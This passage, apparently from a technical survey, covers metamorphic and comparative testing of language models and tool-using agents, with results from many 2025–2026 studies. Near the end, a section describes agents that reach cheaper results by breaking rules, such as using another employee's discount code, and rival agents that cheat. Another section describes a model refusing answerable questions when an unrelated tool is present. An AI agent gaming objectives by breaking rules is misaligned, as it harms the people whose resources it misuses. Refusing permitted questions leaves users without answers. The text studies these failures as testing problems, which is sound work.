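By default, LLMORPH counts two answers as the same if their similarity is above 0.8, out of a maximum of 1, and as different if it is below 0.4. A pair that scores 0.6 therefore violates both a relation that requires the same answer and one that requires different answers. The researchers chose these thresholds by inspecting preliminary results, and the thresholds kept 75% of the genuine violations.

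### Half a million tests

*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, November 2025) reports results for 561,267 test groups, each consisting of an original input and one or more changed versions. The researchers collected 191 relations from earlier papers and implemented 36 of them. They tested GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. Newer models have since overtaken all three, so the reported rates are mainly of historical interest.

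The models violated the relations in 18% of the groups. GPT-4 had the lowest rate (14%), followed by Llama 3 (18%) and Hermes 2 (21%). Violation rates varied much more between relations than between models. Adding an irrelevant sentence produced violations in 11% of groups and paraphrasing in 17%. Removing keywords, which should change the answer, produced violations in 39%. The highest rate was 80%, for a relation that swaps the two people or things in a one-way relationship, so "parent" should become "child".

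The test data came with human labels, so Cho and colleagues could also check whether the model's answer to the original input was right. The table gives the percentage of groups with each combination of results.

| Task | Relation held, original right | Relation held, original wrong | Relation violated, original right | Relation violated, original wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a passage | 67 | 21 | 9 | 3 |
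| Deciding whether one sentence follows from another | 59 | 23 | 13 | 6 |
| Rating how positive a text is | 59 | 13 | 22 | 5 |
| Naming the relationship between two things in a text | 9 | 57 | 4 | 30 |
| Overall (approximate) | 53 | 27 | 11 | 10 |

The original answer was wrong in about 37% of the groups, and the metamorphic relations exposed a problem in only about a quarter of those. The second figure probably understates how well the tests worked, because in the relationship task the researchers picked one of several listed relationships at random as the correct one, so a model that named another valid relationship was marked wrong.

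The 11% in the fourth column are violations in which the original answer was right, so the changed version presumably got a wrong answer. If a paraphrase really keeps the meaning, the original's label applies to it too, so a tester with labels could have found these faults by checking both answers. Cho and colleagues, however, present them as faults that labelled data misses. The tests are more useful when there are no labels. Terragni (2026) argues in *From Untestable to Testable* that one relation can produce millions of tests and is almost certainly cheaper than labelling even a fraction of them.

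### Consistent and wrong

A model that has learned a wrong fact may repeat it however the tester words the question. A model that answers "unknown" to every question satisfies every relation that requires the same answer, much as a relaxation-based oracle reports no bugs in a driving policy that crashes from every state. A relation that requires different answers, such as negation, would catch the second model but not necessarily the first.

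Disagreements do give a lower limit on the number of errors. Suppose each question has one right answer and the changed version has the same one. Let $v$ be the share of pairs in which the two answers differ, and $e$ the share of all answers that are wrong. Every differing pair contains at least one wrong answer out of two, so

$$e \ge \frac{v}{2}.$$

If 20% of pairs disagree, at least 10% of the answers are wrong. The disagreement rate doesn't set an upper limit on errors, since all the answers could be wrong even if no pair disagrees.

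A model's overall accuracy can stay almost the same when questions are reworded, even if its grades on individual questions change. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 older models on paraphrased questions and graded each answer. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, GPT-4.1 was right 38.3% of the time with the original wording, and 38.4% of the time when each question was given its most common grade across all wordings. The two grades differed for 13.9% of the questions, but the gains and losses almost exactly cancelled out.

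### Logic problems and negation

*LGMT* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid ambiguous paraphrases by using formal logic. The tool starts from a reasoning problem written in both English and logical formulas. It changes the formulas by a rule that preserves their meaning, and a language model translates the result back into English. The tested model has to say whether the conclusion is true, false or unknown given the premises, and it should give the same answer to the original and changed problems.

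They tested six models on 3,091 pairs, using 20 types of relation. The table gives the results in per cent.

| Model | Original answer right | Both answers right | Answers differ | Same wrong answer twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 73.3 | 56.8 | 26.8 | 16.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 73.5 | 61.0 | 20.8 | 18.2 |
| o4-mini | 69.4 | 56.2 | 22.1 | 21.7 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 72.4 | 56.7 | 29.4 | 13.9 |
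| DeepSeek Chat | 69.9 | 55.7 | 24.7 | 19.6 |
| Llama 3.3 | 65.4 | 52.4 | 25.4 | 22.2 |

DeepSeek Reasoner contradicted itself most often but repeated the same wrong answer least often. It was about as accurate as GPT-5.2, so a tester who ranked the models by contradictions alone would have underrated it.

Reordering, repeating or otherwise rearranging the premises changed the answer in 16% of pairs on average. Rewriting the conclusion changed the answer in 34%. One such rewrite added "or five times five equals one", which makes no logical difference. Replacing meaningful names with abstract symbols changed the answer in 33%. Combining worked examples with step-by-step reasoning reduced GPT-5.2's overall rate of changed answers from 26.8% to 18.6%, but DeepSeek Chat's rate rose slightly.

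More recent models also have trouble with negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (October 2026), Yoon, Lim and colleagues added words such as "not" or "never" to questions that a model had answered correctly. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer in 52% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 40%. The six open-source models they also tested were, on average, more likely to repeat an answer when they had been more confident in it.

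"Madrid" can't be right for both "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?", so these violations are strong evidence of errors. It is less clear how much they matter in practice, because people rarely ask questions like the second one, and a model might treat the "not" as a typing mistake.

### When the change alters the meaning

Cho and colleagues inspected more than 900 violations by hand and judged 62% of them to be genuine. They sampled three violations from each combination of model, task and relation, so the 62% isn't the rate for all violations. The false-alarm rate ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the task and relation.

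False alarms occurred most often because a test changed the input too much or too little. For example, a relation that adds spelling mistakes turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about Chile. If the misspelling makes the question unintelligible, a different answer isn't necessarily a mistake by the model.

Whether a relation is valid can also depend on the required output. Zheng and colleagues give the example of changing "The movie is good" to "The movie is excellent", which should leave the label "positive" unchanged. But if the model has to give a numerical score, it can reasonably score the second sentence higher.

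"Not" can have more than one formal meaning. Suppose Ann comes to a party if Bob doesn't, and Bob comes if Ann doesn't. Some formal systems treat this as two possible outcomes, while others leave it undefined whether either comes. *Not What You Meant* (2026) reports that two frontier models followed whichever formal meaning the prompt named, on problems of the size tested. If the prompt doesn't name a meaning, a tester could mistake a different reading for an error.

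One remedy is to filter the changed texts with an entailment model, which estimates the probability $P$ that one text follows from another. Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, check both directions and keep a changed text $x'$ only if

$$\min\bigl(P(x \Rightarrow x'),\,P(x' \Rightarrow x)\bigr) > \tau,$$

where $x$ is the original and $\tau$ is a threshold. They also reject texts that have become much less fluent. However, one of their own examples changes "It provides a fresh perspective" to "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective", and this pair still scores 0.65. A higher threshold would reject it, but would also throw away more good paraphrases.

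Faghih and colleagues used a threshold of 0.75 and also had a language model check each paraphrase. Human reviewers agreed with 92% to 98% of the decisions on about 1,250 pairs. If each paraphrase has a 4% chance of changing the question, a set of five has an 18% chance of containing at least one that does. GPT-4.1 received more than one grade for 8% to 30% of the questions, depending on the dataset, and bad paraphrases could explain some of those cases. But the researchers reached the same conclusions with a stricter check that used several judges.

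The logic-based method should have fewer such problems, and Zhou and colleagues found only 5 false alarms in a sample of 360 violations (1.4%). GPT-5.4 screened the sample, and people checked only the 54 cases it flagged. The screening covered whether the new English text matched the new formulas, but not whether the original text matched the original formulas.

One of the paper's examples shows why this matters. In the original problem, a text-summarisation system "is trained with machine learning algorithms", and the tested model correctly concludes that supervised learning was used. The new version replaces most of the names with symbols and turns this premise into a rule: if the system is trained with something, that thing is a machine learning algorithm. The rule would hold even if the system were trained with nothing, but the conclusion now requires at least one such algorithm to exist,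 which none of the premises guarantees.

The model therefore answered "unknown". Zhou and colleagues count the pair as a failure, although both answers were correct for the text the model received. Their screening would not catch this false alarm, because the new text matches the formulas. The real false-alarm rate may therefore be well above 1.4%, particularly for relations that replace names with symbols. To find these cases, someone would have to check the original translations into logic, which would take much of the labour that the method is meant to save.

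### When the comparison is wrong

Two answers that mean the same thing can have embeddings different enough to trigger a false alarm. In the question-answering task, 31% of the false alarms that Cho and colleagues found arose because "unknown" and a similar reply were counted as different answers. In the relationship task, 24% arose because two different answers were both right. For example, Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I.

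The test can also miss a real contradiction, because two long answers on the same topic may have very similar embeddings even if one says that a food is safe and the other says that it isn't. As Terragni points out, the comparison program effectively becomes part of the test oracle, so testers have to check it too.

The simplest way to avoid comparison errors is to make the model choose its answer from a fixed list. The researchers found none when the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, which has three possible answers. But a fixed list rules out many of the questions people ask, and two wrong answers are more likely to match when there are only three options.

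Another remedy is to have a language model read both answers and decide whether they agree. LLMORPH already makes two or three model calls per input, so this would add another call to each test. The tester would also need some human judgements to find out how often that model's decisions are wrong.

### When the same question gets different answers

A model's answers can also contradict each other without any change in wording, because models usually generate text partly at random. Suppose a model answers "yes" in 70% of runs and "no" in 30%, however the question is worded. If a tester compares one answer to each of two wordings, the chance that they differ is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42%, even though the wording has no effect.

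Such a violation is misleading only about the cause. If the question has one right answer, the model still answered wrongly in at least one of the two runs. A test that changes the question's meaning or compares the answers incorrectly is a more serious problem, because both answers may then be right.

Testers often reduce the randomness by making the model choose the most likely next word every time. This takes no extra work, but it hides variation that users may encounter. Zheng and colleagues note that hardware and software differences can still change the output, and some models don't allow the setting.

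The logic-based study used this setting where it could, but doesn't report how often a model changed its answer to an identical question. Its lowest rates give a rough upper limit on this random variation. Claude 4.5 Sonnet changed its answer in only 6% of pairs when the tool split a premise of the form "A and B" in two, so random variation probably explains only a small part of the 30% rate when the tool rewrote the conclusion.

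Repeating the tests gives a better estimate but requires many more runs. Cho and colleagues reran 99,099 groups that had produced violations, for a total of ten runs each. The violation occurred in at least six runs for 62% of the groups and in all ten for 28%.

Keeping only the most repeatable violations would still leave many of the other false alarms. Of the violations caused by a faulty input change, 46% occurred in all ten runs, compared with 21% of genuine violations. This makes sense because a change that alters a question's meaning may also alter its right answer, and correct answers to the two versions would then differ in every run.

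To measure the effect of wording, a tester has to compare disagreement between wordings with disagreement between repeated runs of one wording. In *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*, Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026) asked both models 15 questions about bird flu. They ran each question's original form and five reformulations 30 times per model, which gave 5,400 answers. Average similarity was between 0.93 and 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1, and GPT-5's score was higher between reformulations than between repeated runs.

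That comparison isn't quite fair. Before comparing the reformulations, the researchers averaged the embeddings of the 30 answers to each one, which cancels out most of the random variation, but they didn't do this when comparing repeated runs. They also rescaled the similarities, so a score of 0.93 corresponds to an ordinary cosine similarity of 0.86. The scores suggest that the answers had broadly similar content, but the answers could still contradict each other on important details.

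### Is an inconsistency a decision bug?

The definition of a policy bug can apply to a single answer from a language model. The state is the complete prompt, the action is the answer, and the testing objective is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a right answer exists, a wrong one scores 1 less than the best possible answer, so the prompt is a bug.

An inconsistency proves that the model answered at least one of the two prompts incorrectly, but only if correct answers must satisfy the relation and the tester compared the answers correctly. It doesn't show which answer is wrong. In the Highway game, the tester could see that the policy survived with more cars on the road and crashed with fewer, so the bug had to be in the easier state. When a language model gives two contradictory answers, the tester usually can't see which one, if either, is correct.

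Some tasks can be checked automatically, for example by running a program the model has written. If the model's program works for one wording of the request and fails for another, the second prompt is a bug, and the first answer shows that the model could have avoided the failure. If several answers are acceptable, as with summaries of an article, two different answers may both be the best possible, in which case neither prompt is a bug.

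## Do the methods extend to language agents that act over many steps?

A language agent is a language model that acts over many steps, usually by calling tools (programs such as a flight search or a calendar). After each call, the model reads the result and decides what to do next. An early mistake can therefore go unnoticed until the end of the run, as with the truck that accelerates for one step too long.

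The tests for games and planning tasks rely on five things: a state the tester can save and restore, a testing objective, changes known to make the task easier, enough resources for repeated runs, and a model or simulator in which to search for better plans. Testers can have all five for a tool-using agent, but some take work to set up.

### Saving and restoring the state

Part of the agent's state lies outside the language model, in bookings, files and messages. *ComplexMCP* (2026), a benchmark with seven simulated applications and over 150 tools, keeps all of this external state in one nested dictionary, which a program can copy and restore. A random seed fixes the starting contents and the temporary errors that the tools produce. Testers can't control a live website this way. They can't unsend an email or reliably undo a purchase, so the tests need a simulated environment, often called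 a sandbox.

The rest of the state is the conversation history. In ReAct, a common agent design, the surrounding program resends the whole record of earlier calls and results to the model at every step. To return to step 7, the tester restores the dictionary and resends the record up to that point. This requires the same version of the model and a complete record, so it may not work if the provider hides some of the model's reasoning.

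Earlier conversation can change a model's answers even when it contains nothing useful for the next question. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave six models general-knowledge questions along with a tool that the questions didn't require. They then repeated the questions in conversations where the model had already used the tool successfully for something else. When the tool was first made available, 1,056 answers that had been correct without it became wrong. After the earlier tool use was added, 410 of these were correct again, but 232 answers that had stayed correct became wrong. Each question ran only once per condition, so some of these changes may be random. Still, a tester who restores the database but starts a fresh conversation is testing the agent in a different state from the original.

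### Objectives and the price of a run

One request can have many acceptable results. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes correctness for agents as "distributional rather than point-valued", because the same query can produce different responses that are all fine. Testers can avoid much of this problem by checking the final state of the sandbox instead of the agent's words. ComplexMCP computes two rates:

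$$R_c=\frac{M}{T},\qquad R_b=\frac{M_b}{T},$$

where $T$ is the number of entries that should change, $M$ is the number that the agent changed correctly, and $M_b$ is the number that it changed but should have left alone. If a task requires four changes, and the agent makes all four but also deletes an unrelated message, then $R_c = 1$ and $R_b = 0.25$. The run fails, because a correct run needs $R_c = 1$ and $R_b = 0$.

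Running a language agent many times takes much more computation than running a small game-playing network. An average ComplexMCP task takes 12 model calls, each with about 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of instructions and tool descriptions, so one run uses about 360,000 tokens. A test with 20 runs from each of two states would use 14.4 million tokens. Applying the Highway bug oracle to such an agent would use up to about 9 billion tokens for a single test state, because the oracle compares the state with up to 500 harder versions at 50 runs each.

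Discounts for repeated text lower the cost. At the prices in the ComplexMCP example, a repeated token costs a tenth as much as a new one, so the 12 calls cost as much as 2.1 calls at full price. Even so, a tester can afford dozens of comparisons rather than thousands, and has to choose them carefully.

### A booking agent with a larger budget

Suppose an agent has to book a hotel room near a conference. A program checks that the final booking has the right dates and location and stays within the budget. With a budget of 300, the agent succeeds in 18 of 20 runs. When the tester raises the budget to 400 and changes nothing else, the agent succeeds in 11 of 20.

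Every booking allowed by the first budget is also allowed by the second, so the larger budget is a relaxation. By definition, a bug requires that a better policy exist, and one is easy to build here. A short program could replace "400" with "300" in the request before the agent reads it, and the agent would then succeed about 90% of the time. The estimated gap at the larger budget is therefore at least 35 percentage points.

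The difference could still be luck. In total, 29 of the 40 runs succeeded. If the budget made no difference, the probability that at least 18 of those successes would fall in the first group is

$$p=\sum_{k=18}^{20}\frac{\binom{20}{k}\binom{20}{29-k}}{\binom{40}{29}}\approx 0.015.$$

This is a one-sided Fisher test, which suits the question because only a drop at the larger budget would indicate a bug.

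A $p$ of 0.015 is fairly strong evidence if the tester planned only this comparison, but not if they tried 20 pairs of requests and picked out this one. The Bonferroni correction would then divide the usual threshold of 0.05 by 20, giving 0.0025, and the result would no longer pass. With twice as many runs and the same success rates (36 and 22 out of 40), $p$ would be about 0.0004, which would pass.

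Doubling every test is wasteful, though. The tester can use the first 20 runs per state to find suspicious pairs, then repeat only those and judge them by the new runs alone. If three pairs look suspicious, the threshold for the new runs is 0.05/3, or about 0.017, and the total is 920 runs instead of 1,600. Unclear results also need their own verdict. AgentAssay, one of the tools in the survey by Zheng and colleagues, reports "inconclusive" as well as pass and fail.

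Whether a higher budget relaxes the task depends on how the tools work. Suppose the hotel search reads the budget from the user's account and shows only the ten most expensive rooms within that budget. Raising the budget from 300 to 400 may then push the suitable room off the list, so that no agent could book it. The comparison also depends on the objective. If a customer who offers 400 expects a better room, a booking that was good enough at 300 may no longer count as a success.

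### Tools that the agent could ignore

No published study seems to have tested tool-using language agents with budgets or deadlines in this way. But several have compared agents with and without an extra tool, which is usually also a relaxation, because an agent can do everything it could do without the tool by not calling it.

The clearest case is an experiment by Paturi and colleagues. They wrote 500 questions that the models could answer from memory, such as which planet is closest to the Sun, and offered a related tool that couldn't supply the answer, such as a lookup of astronomical data. With the tool available, the share of correct answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5%.

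| Model | Correct without tool (%) | Correct with unneeded tool (%) | Called the tool (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4 | 23.4 | 7.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6 | 59.4 | 19.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 65.6 | 26.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8 | 38.0 | 76.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8 | 94.6 | 2.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6 | 100.0 | 16.0 |

Flash-Lite rarely called the tool, so it would have scored well on a test that checked only for unnecessary calls. Most of its failures came from declining to answer. For example, it correctly identified an anemometer when it had no tool, but with a weather tool available, it replied that it could only provide weather information.

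A company that deploys a weather assistant may want that reply, in which case the refusal isn't a bug. But the test included no instruction to stay within the tool's subject, and adding one sentence about scope raised Flash-Lite's score to 64.4%. The questions also needed only one answer and at most a few tool calls, so the result provides little evidence about long runs.

Studies of longer tasks have mixed results. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), four models damaged documents more when they edited them with tools than when they wrote out the new version directly. The extra damage averaged 6%, and was about 3% for GPT 5.4, the best of the four. If the tools allowed an agent to write a whole file at once, it could have avoided the extra damage by copying the direct method.

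By contrast, *InData* (2025) found that large models analysed data better with all 100 tools than with only the ones they needed, while smaller models did worse. In *Eta Given Delta* (2026), removing two unhelpful tools made no significant difference to GPT-5.3-Codex. That experiment could have missed a moderate effect, because it had only 25 tasks and the agent solved 8 of them with all its tools.

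### Rewording the request and fuzzing the system

Other tests change the request without making the task easier or harder. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) rewords a request, reorders its conditions or adds irrelevant details, and a program checks whether the agent still reaches an equivalent final state. For a flight booking, the program checks that the reservation is confirmed and has the right passenger. Unlike most paraphrase tests of single answers, this check also shows whether the agent failed on the original request or the changed one.

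Gupta tested two models and two agent designs on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 155 of 160 runs (96.9%) with the original requests and 141 of 160 (88.1%) with the more heavily changed ones. GPT-4o's success rate fell by a similar amount.

In half of these runs, tools could also fail at random. The heavier changes included corrections in the middle of a task, which can make a request harder to follow. Together, the runs are reasonable evidence that wording mattered, but each combination of settings ran only twice, which is too few to show which of the 20 tasks had a bug.

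Fuzzing has also been applied to language agents, with a different kind of oracle. *FLARE* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 applications in which several agents work together. The tool uses a language model to extract, from the source code, a description of what each agent should do. The fuzzer then varies the models, their randomness and the order in which agents speak. It keeps the user's request fixed, because changing it could change the correct result. One language model looks for behavior that departs from the description, and another checks its reports.

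FLARE found 61 failures, of which only 5 were crashes. Three existing fuzzers found 2 to 6 crashes each and none of the other failures. A manual check of the extracted descriptions found errors in 3 of 64 parts.

An agent can depart from its description even when no other policy could do better. In one application, an agent that makes videos had to speak twice in a row to end the work, but the settings didn't allow that, so it looped forever. Changing the agent's decisions wouldn't have helped. Somebody has to repair the surroundings, as with the pallet that blocks the warehouse robot. *LogicHunter* (2026) goes further and tests the software frameworks that agents run on.

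The survey by Zheng and colleagues describes only a few tests of autonomous agents, and none compares a task with an easier one or pits the tested agent against a rival. Terragni suggests another relation for systems of several agents, namely that under suitable conditions, calling the agents in a different order shouldn't change the final answer.

### Better routes that the agent couldn't have known about

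A test can also change a decision in the middle of a run and let the agent continue, much like the lookahead oracle for planning policies. *Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) does this with four models that move through simulated homes and look for an object. These models follow written instructions, but they are navigation networks rather than language models.

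In one test, Wu and colleagues replaced the action halfway through a successful run. In others, they sent the agent towards a different object for the first quarter of the run, narrowed its camera view or changed the lighting. If the agent then reached the original object in fewer steps, they reported the original run as non-optimal. On average, 31.9% of the tests led to a report. An agent that had taken 367 steps to find a toilet needed 113 after the tester gave it an intermediate goal.

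The shorter run proves that a shorter route existed, but not that the agent should have taken it, because the agent didn't know where the object was. In one example, the detour helped by letting the agent see more of the home early. A detour can also reveal the object by luck, just as a driver in the more dangerous lane can get through by luck. If a change affected only luck, the new run would be shorter in up to half of the tests, so a rate of 31.9% on its own is weak evidence of bad decisions.

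Language agents also often have to act without all the relevant information. A booking agent can't know which site has the cheapest flight until it has looked, so it would be unfair to compare it with a planner that can see the whole database. A fair test repeats the comparison with the cheapest flight on different sites and checks whether another way of searching does better on average.

### Planning tasks with an exact referee

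Formal planning tasks avoid most of these problems. The task description contains everything relevant, a program called a validator checks every action, and a planner can search for a better plan. PlanBench is an early benchmark of this kind for language models. Its Blocksworld problems are small, with at most five blocks, and can all be solved in 16 actions or fewer, but older models often failed them.

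*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compares language models with planners on 360 tasks, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234 with half an hour per task. The table shows the number solved out of 45 in each domain. The last column shows results when random strings replaced all the names in the tasks.

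| Domain | LAMA | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 28 | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack | 18 | 23 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile | 10 | 21 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic | 45 | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers | 34 | 31 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban | 21 | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner | 15 | 30 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport | 33 | 33 | 30 | 34 |

In Miconic, the planners' plans prove that all nine of Gemini's failures were avoidable. In Rovers, LAMA's plans prove that at least 18 of its failures were. In Childsnack, Gemini solved at least 21 tasks that Scorpion Maidu couldn't, so a tester who relied on that planner would learn little about a model of similar strength.

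The random names also provide an exact metamorphic test, because renaming doesn't change which plans work. If the model solves only one version of a task, the same plan with the names translated would solve the other. With random names, Gemini solved 14 fewer tasks in total but four more in Transport, so at least four of its failures with ordinary names were bugs.

In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed progressively more of the predicates in Blocksworld tasks. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with the original names to 40.0% with every predicate renamed. The model never refused, but it produced more malformed or impossible actions.

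For plan cost, the tester needs more than a valid plan. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, built Blocksworld tasks whose lowest cost follows from a formula:

$$C_{opt}=\sum_{b\in T}2\,\text{depth}(b)+2(|T|-1),$$

where $T$ is the set of blocks that must form the goal tower and $\text{depth}(b)$ is the number of blocks on top of $b$. Moving a block takes two actions. If three goal blocks have 2, 0 and 3 blocks on top of them, the best plan takes 2 × 5 + 2 × 2 = 14 actions.

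They describe Gemini 3 Pro as following this optimum almost perfectly, even with more than 100 goal blocks, but the model found an optimal plan for only 21% of the tasks in this series. It found a valid plan for about 58%, so most of its valid plans were at least slightly worse than optimal. When each starting tower contained two goal blocks, the share of optimal plans fell to 10%, and valid plans were typically 25% to 35% worse than optimal. An optimal planner with a limit of 60 seconds solved none of the tasks, so the formula exposed bugs that the planner would have missed.

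Exact plan costs may become easier to compute. In *LeanPlan* (2026), Pereira describes a planner that uses cost estimates written by GPT-5.6 Sol, each with a computer-checked proof that it never exceeds the true cost. Across 13 domains, the planner solved more tasks in total than Scorpion, a leading optimal planner.

### Planning a task and acting in it

Most of these results concern plans that a model writes out in full. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) also had models carry out such tasks one tool call at a time. The agents could inspect the situation or change it, and a hidden planning model checked every change. The run ended if an action's precondition didn't hold.

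Acting is never harder than planning here if the limit on tool calls is high enough, because an agent can request the task description, work out a complete plan and then carry it out. The researchers set the limit at three times the length of the shortest plan, or 20 calls if that is more. For a task whose shortest plan has ten steps, the agent has 30 calls and needs only 15: four to read the task, ten to act and one to finish.

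The best combination of model and method solved 78% of the 40 solvable tasks by planning, but only 40% by acting. The planning system therefore solved at least about 15 tasks that the best agent failed, and so served as a rival in the sense of differential testing. The agent's failures were already known to be avoidable because the tasks had solutions, but the comparison also shows that a language model could find the plan.

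The agents changed the situation far more often than they inspected it, and most failed runs ended when an agent tried an action whose preconditions weren't met. Many real tools would return an error message and let the agent try again, so the 40% may be higher in ordinary use. Some of the models were older and cheaper, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, and each method ran once per task.

Ten more tasks had no solution. Failing them isn't a bug if the objective is to reach the goal, but the researchers also asked for a correct report that the task was impossible. The systems gave this report in fewer than 10% of runs. Under that second objective, the runs without one are bugs, because any policy can say that a task is impossible.

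### Cheaper plans that break the rules

Suppose a company's booking agent books a legitimate flight for 380, but a search through all possible tool calls finds one for 210 that uses another employee's discount code. If the objective is price alone, the oracle reports a gap of 170 and marks the legitimate booking as a bug. Training the agent on such reports would teach it to cheat to get lower prices.

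The objective therefore has to include the rules. A simple way to do this is to give any run that breaks a rule an infinite cost, so that it can never count as the better plan. In a formal planning task, the rule can be a precondition of an action, so that the agent can apply a discount code only if it belongs to the traveller. To check for violations, the tester needs the record of actions as well as the final state, since a properly discounted ticket and an improperly discounted one can look identical.

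ComplexMCP's check for unwanted changes catches an agent that frees a seat by cancelling a colleague's reservation, but not one that reads a private file without changing anything. Unwritten rules are a harder problem. A planner that searches for the best-scoring plan will tend to find unwanted actions that the written rules don't forbid, and a longer search will find more of them.

Rival agents raise the same difficulty, because a rival may win by breaking the rules. Even a low rate of cheating can make a comparison misleading. Suppose a rival beats the tested agent on 5 of 100 tasks and cheats on 4 of 100. If it cheats mainly on tasks that are hard to solve honestly, most of its five wins may not be evidence of a bug in the tested agent. The tester therefore has to read the record of every win before reporting a bug.

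### Which methods carry over

| Method | What still works | What has to change | Evidence with language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | A better permitted plan proves a bug | Someone must describe the tools and rules formally | Good for planning tasks, little for everyday tools |
| Lookahead | Forcing an action can expose a better run | The sandbox must restore the history too, and luck must average out | Only a similar test on navigation models |
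| Relaxations | The proof covers budgets, deadlines and tools that the agent can ignore | Fewer pairs, more runs per pair and a correction for the number of pairs | Experiments with extra tools |
| Dominance functions | The proof holds for formal tasks with certain outcomes | Everyday tools need a complete written model | None found |
| Rival agents | A better permitted run proves a bug | The tester must check for cheating and repeat the runs | Planning against acting, but no dedicated test found |
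| Fuzzing | Small changes produce new test states | Runs are too expensive for very large test pools | FLARE, with a language model as judge |
| Fault location | The tester can restart from saved steps | Success rates must replace proofs that a state is safe | None found |

Rival agents are probably the easiest untried method to start with, because developers already have several models that can use the same tools. Training a challenger from logs, as Delta does for small control policies, would be much more work.

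Methods for locating faults need the most adaptation. In a formal task, the validator identifies the first impossible action, but an earlier legal action may already have put the goal out of reach. With a sandbox, the tester could save the state before each step and rerun the agent from each saved state. For a 12-step task with 20 reruns per state, this takes 240 partial runs. If the agent succeeds in 90% of runs from before step 7 but only 30% from after it, the decision in step 7 is the most likely cause of the failure.

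The tester can then restore the sandbox to its state after step 7 and start the agent in a new conversation containing only the original request. If the agent still fails, the decision may have damaged the bookings or files. If it succeeds, the task was still possible, and something in the conversation history was causing the failure.
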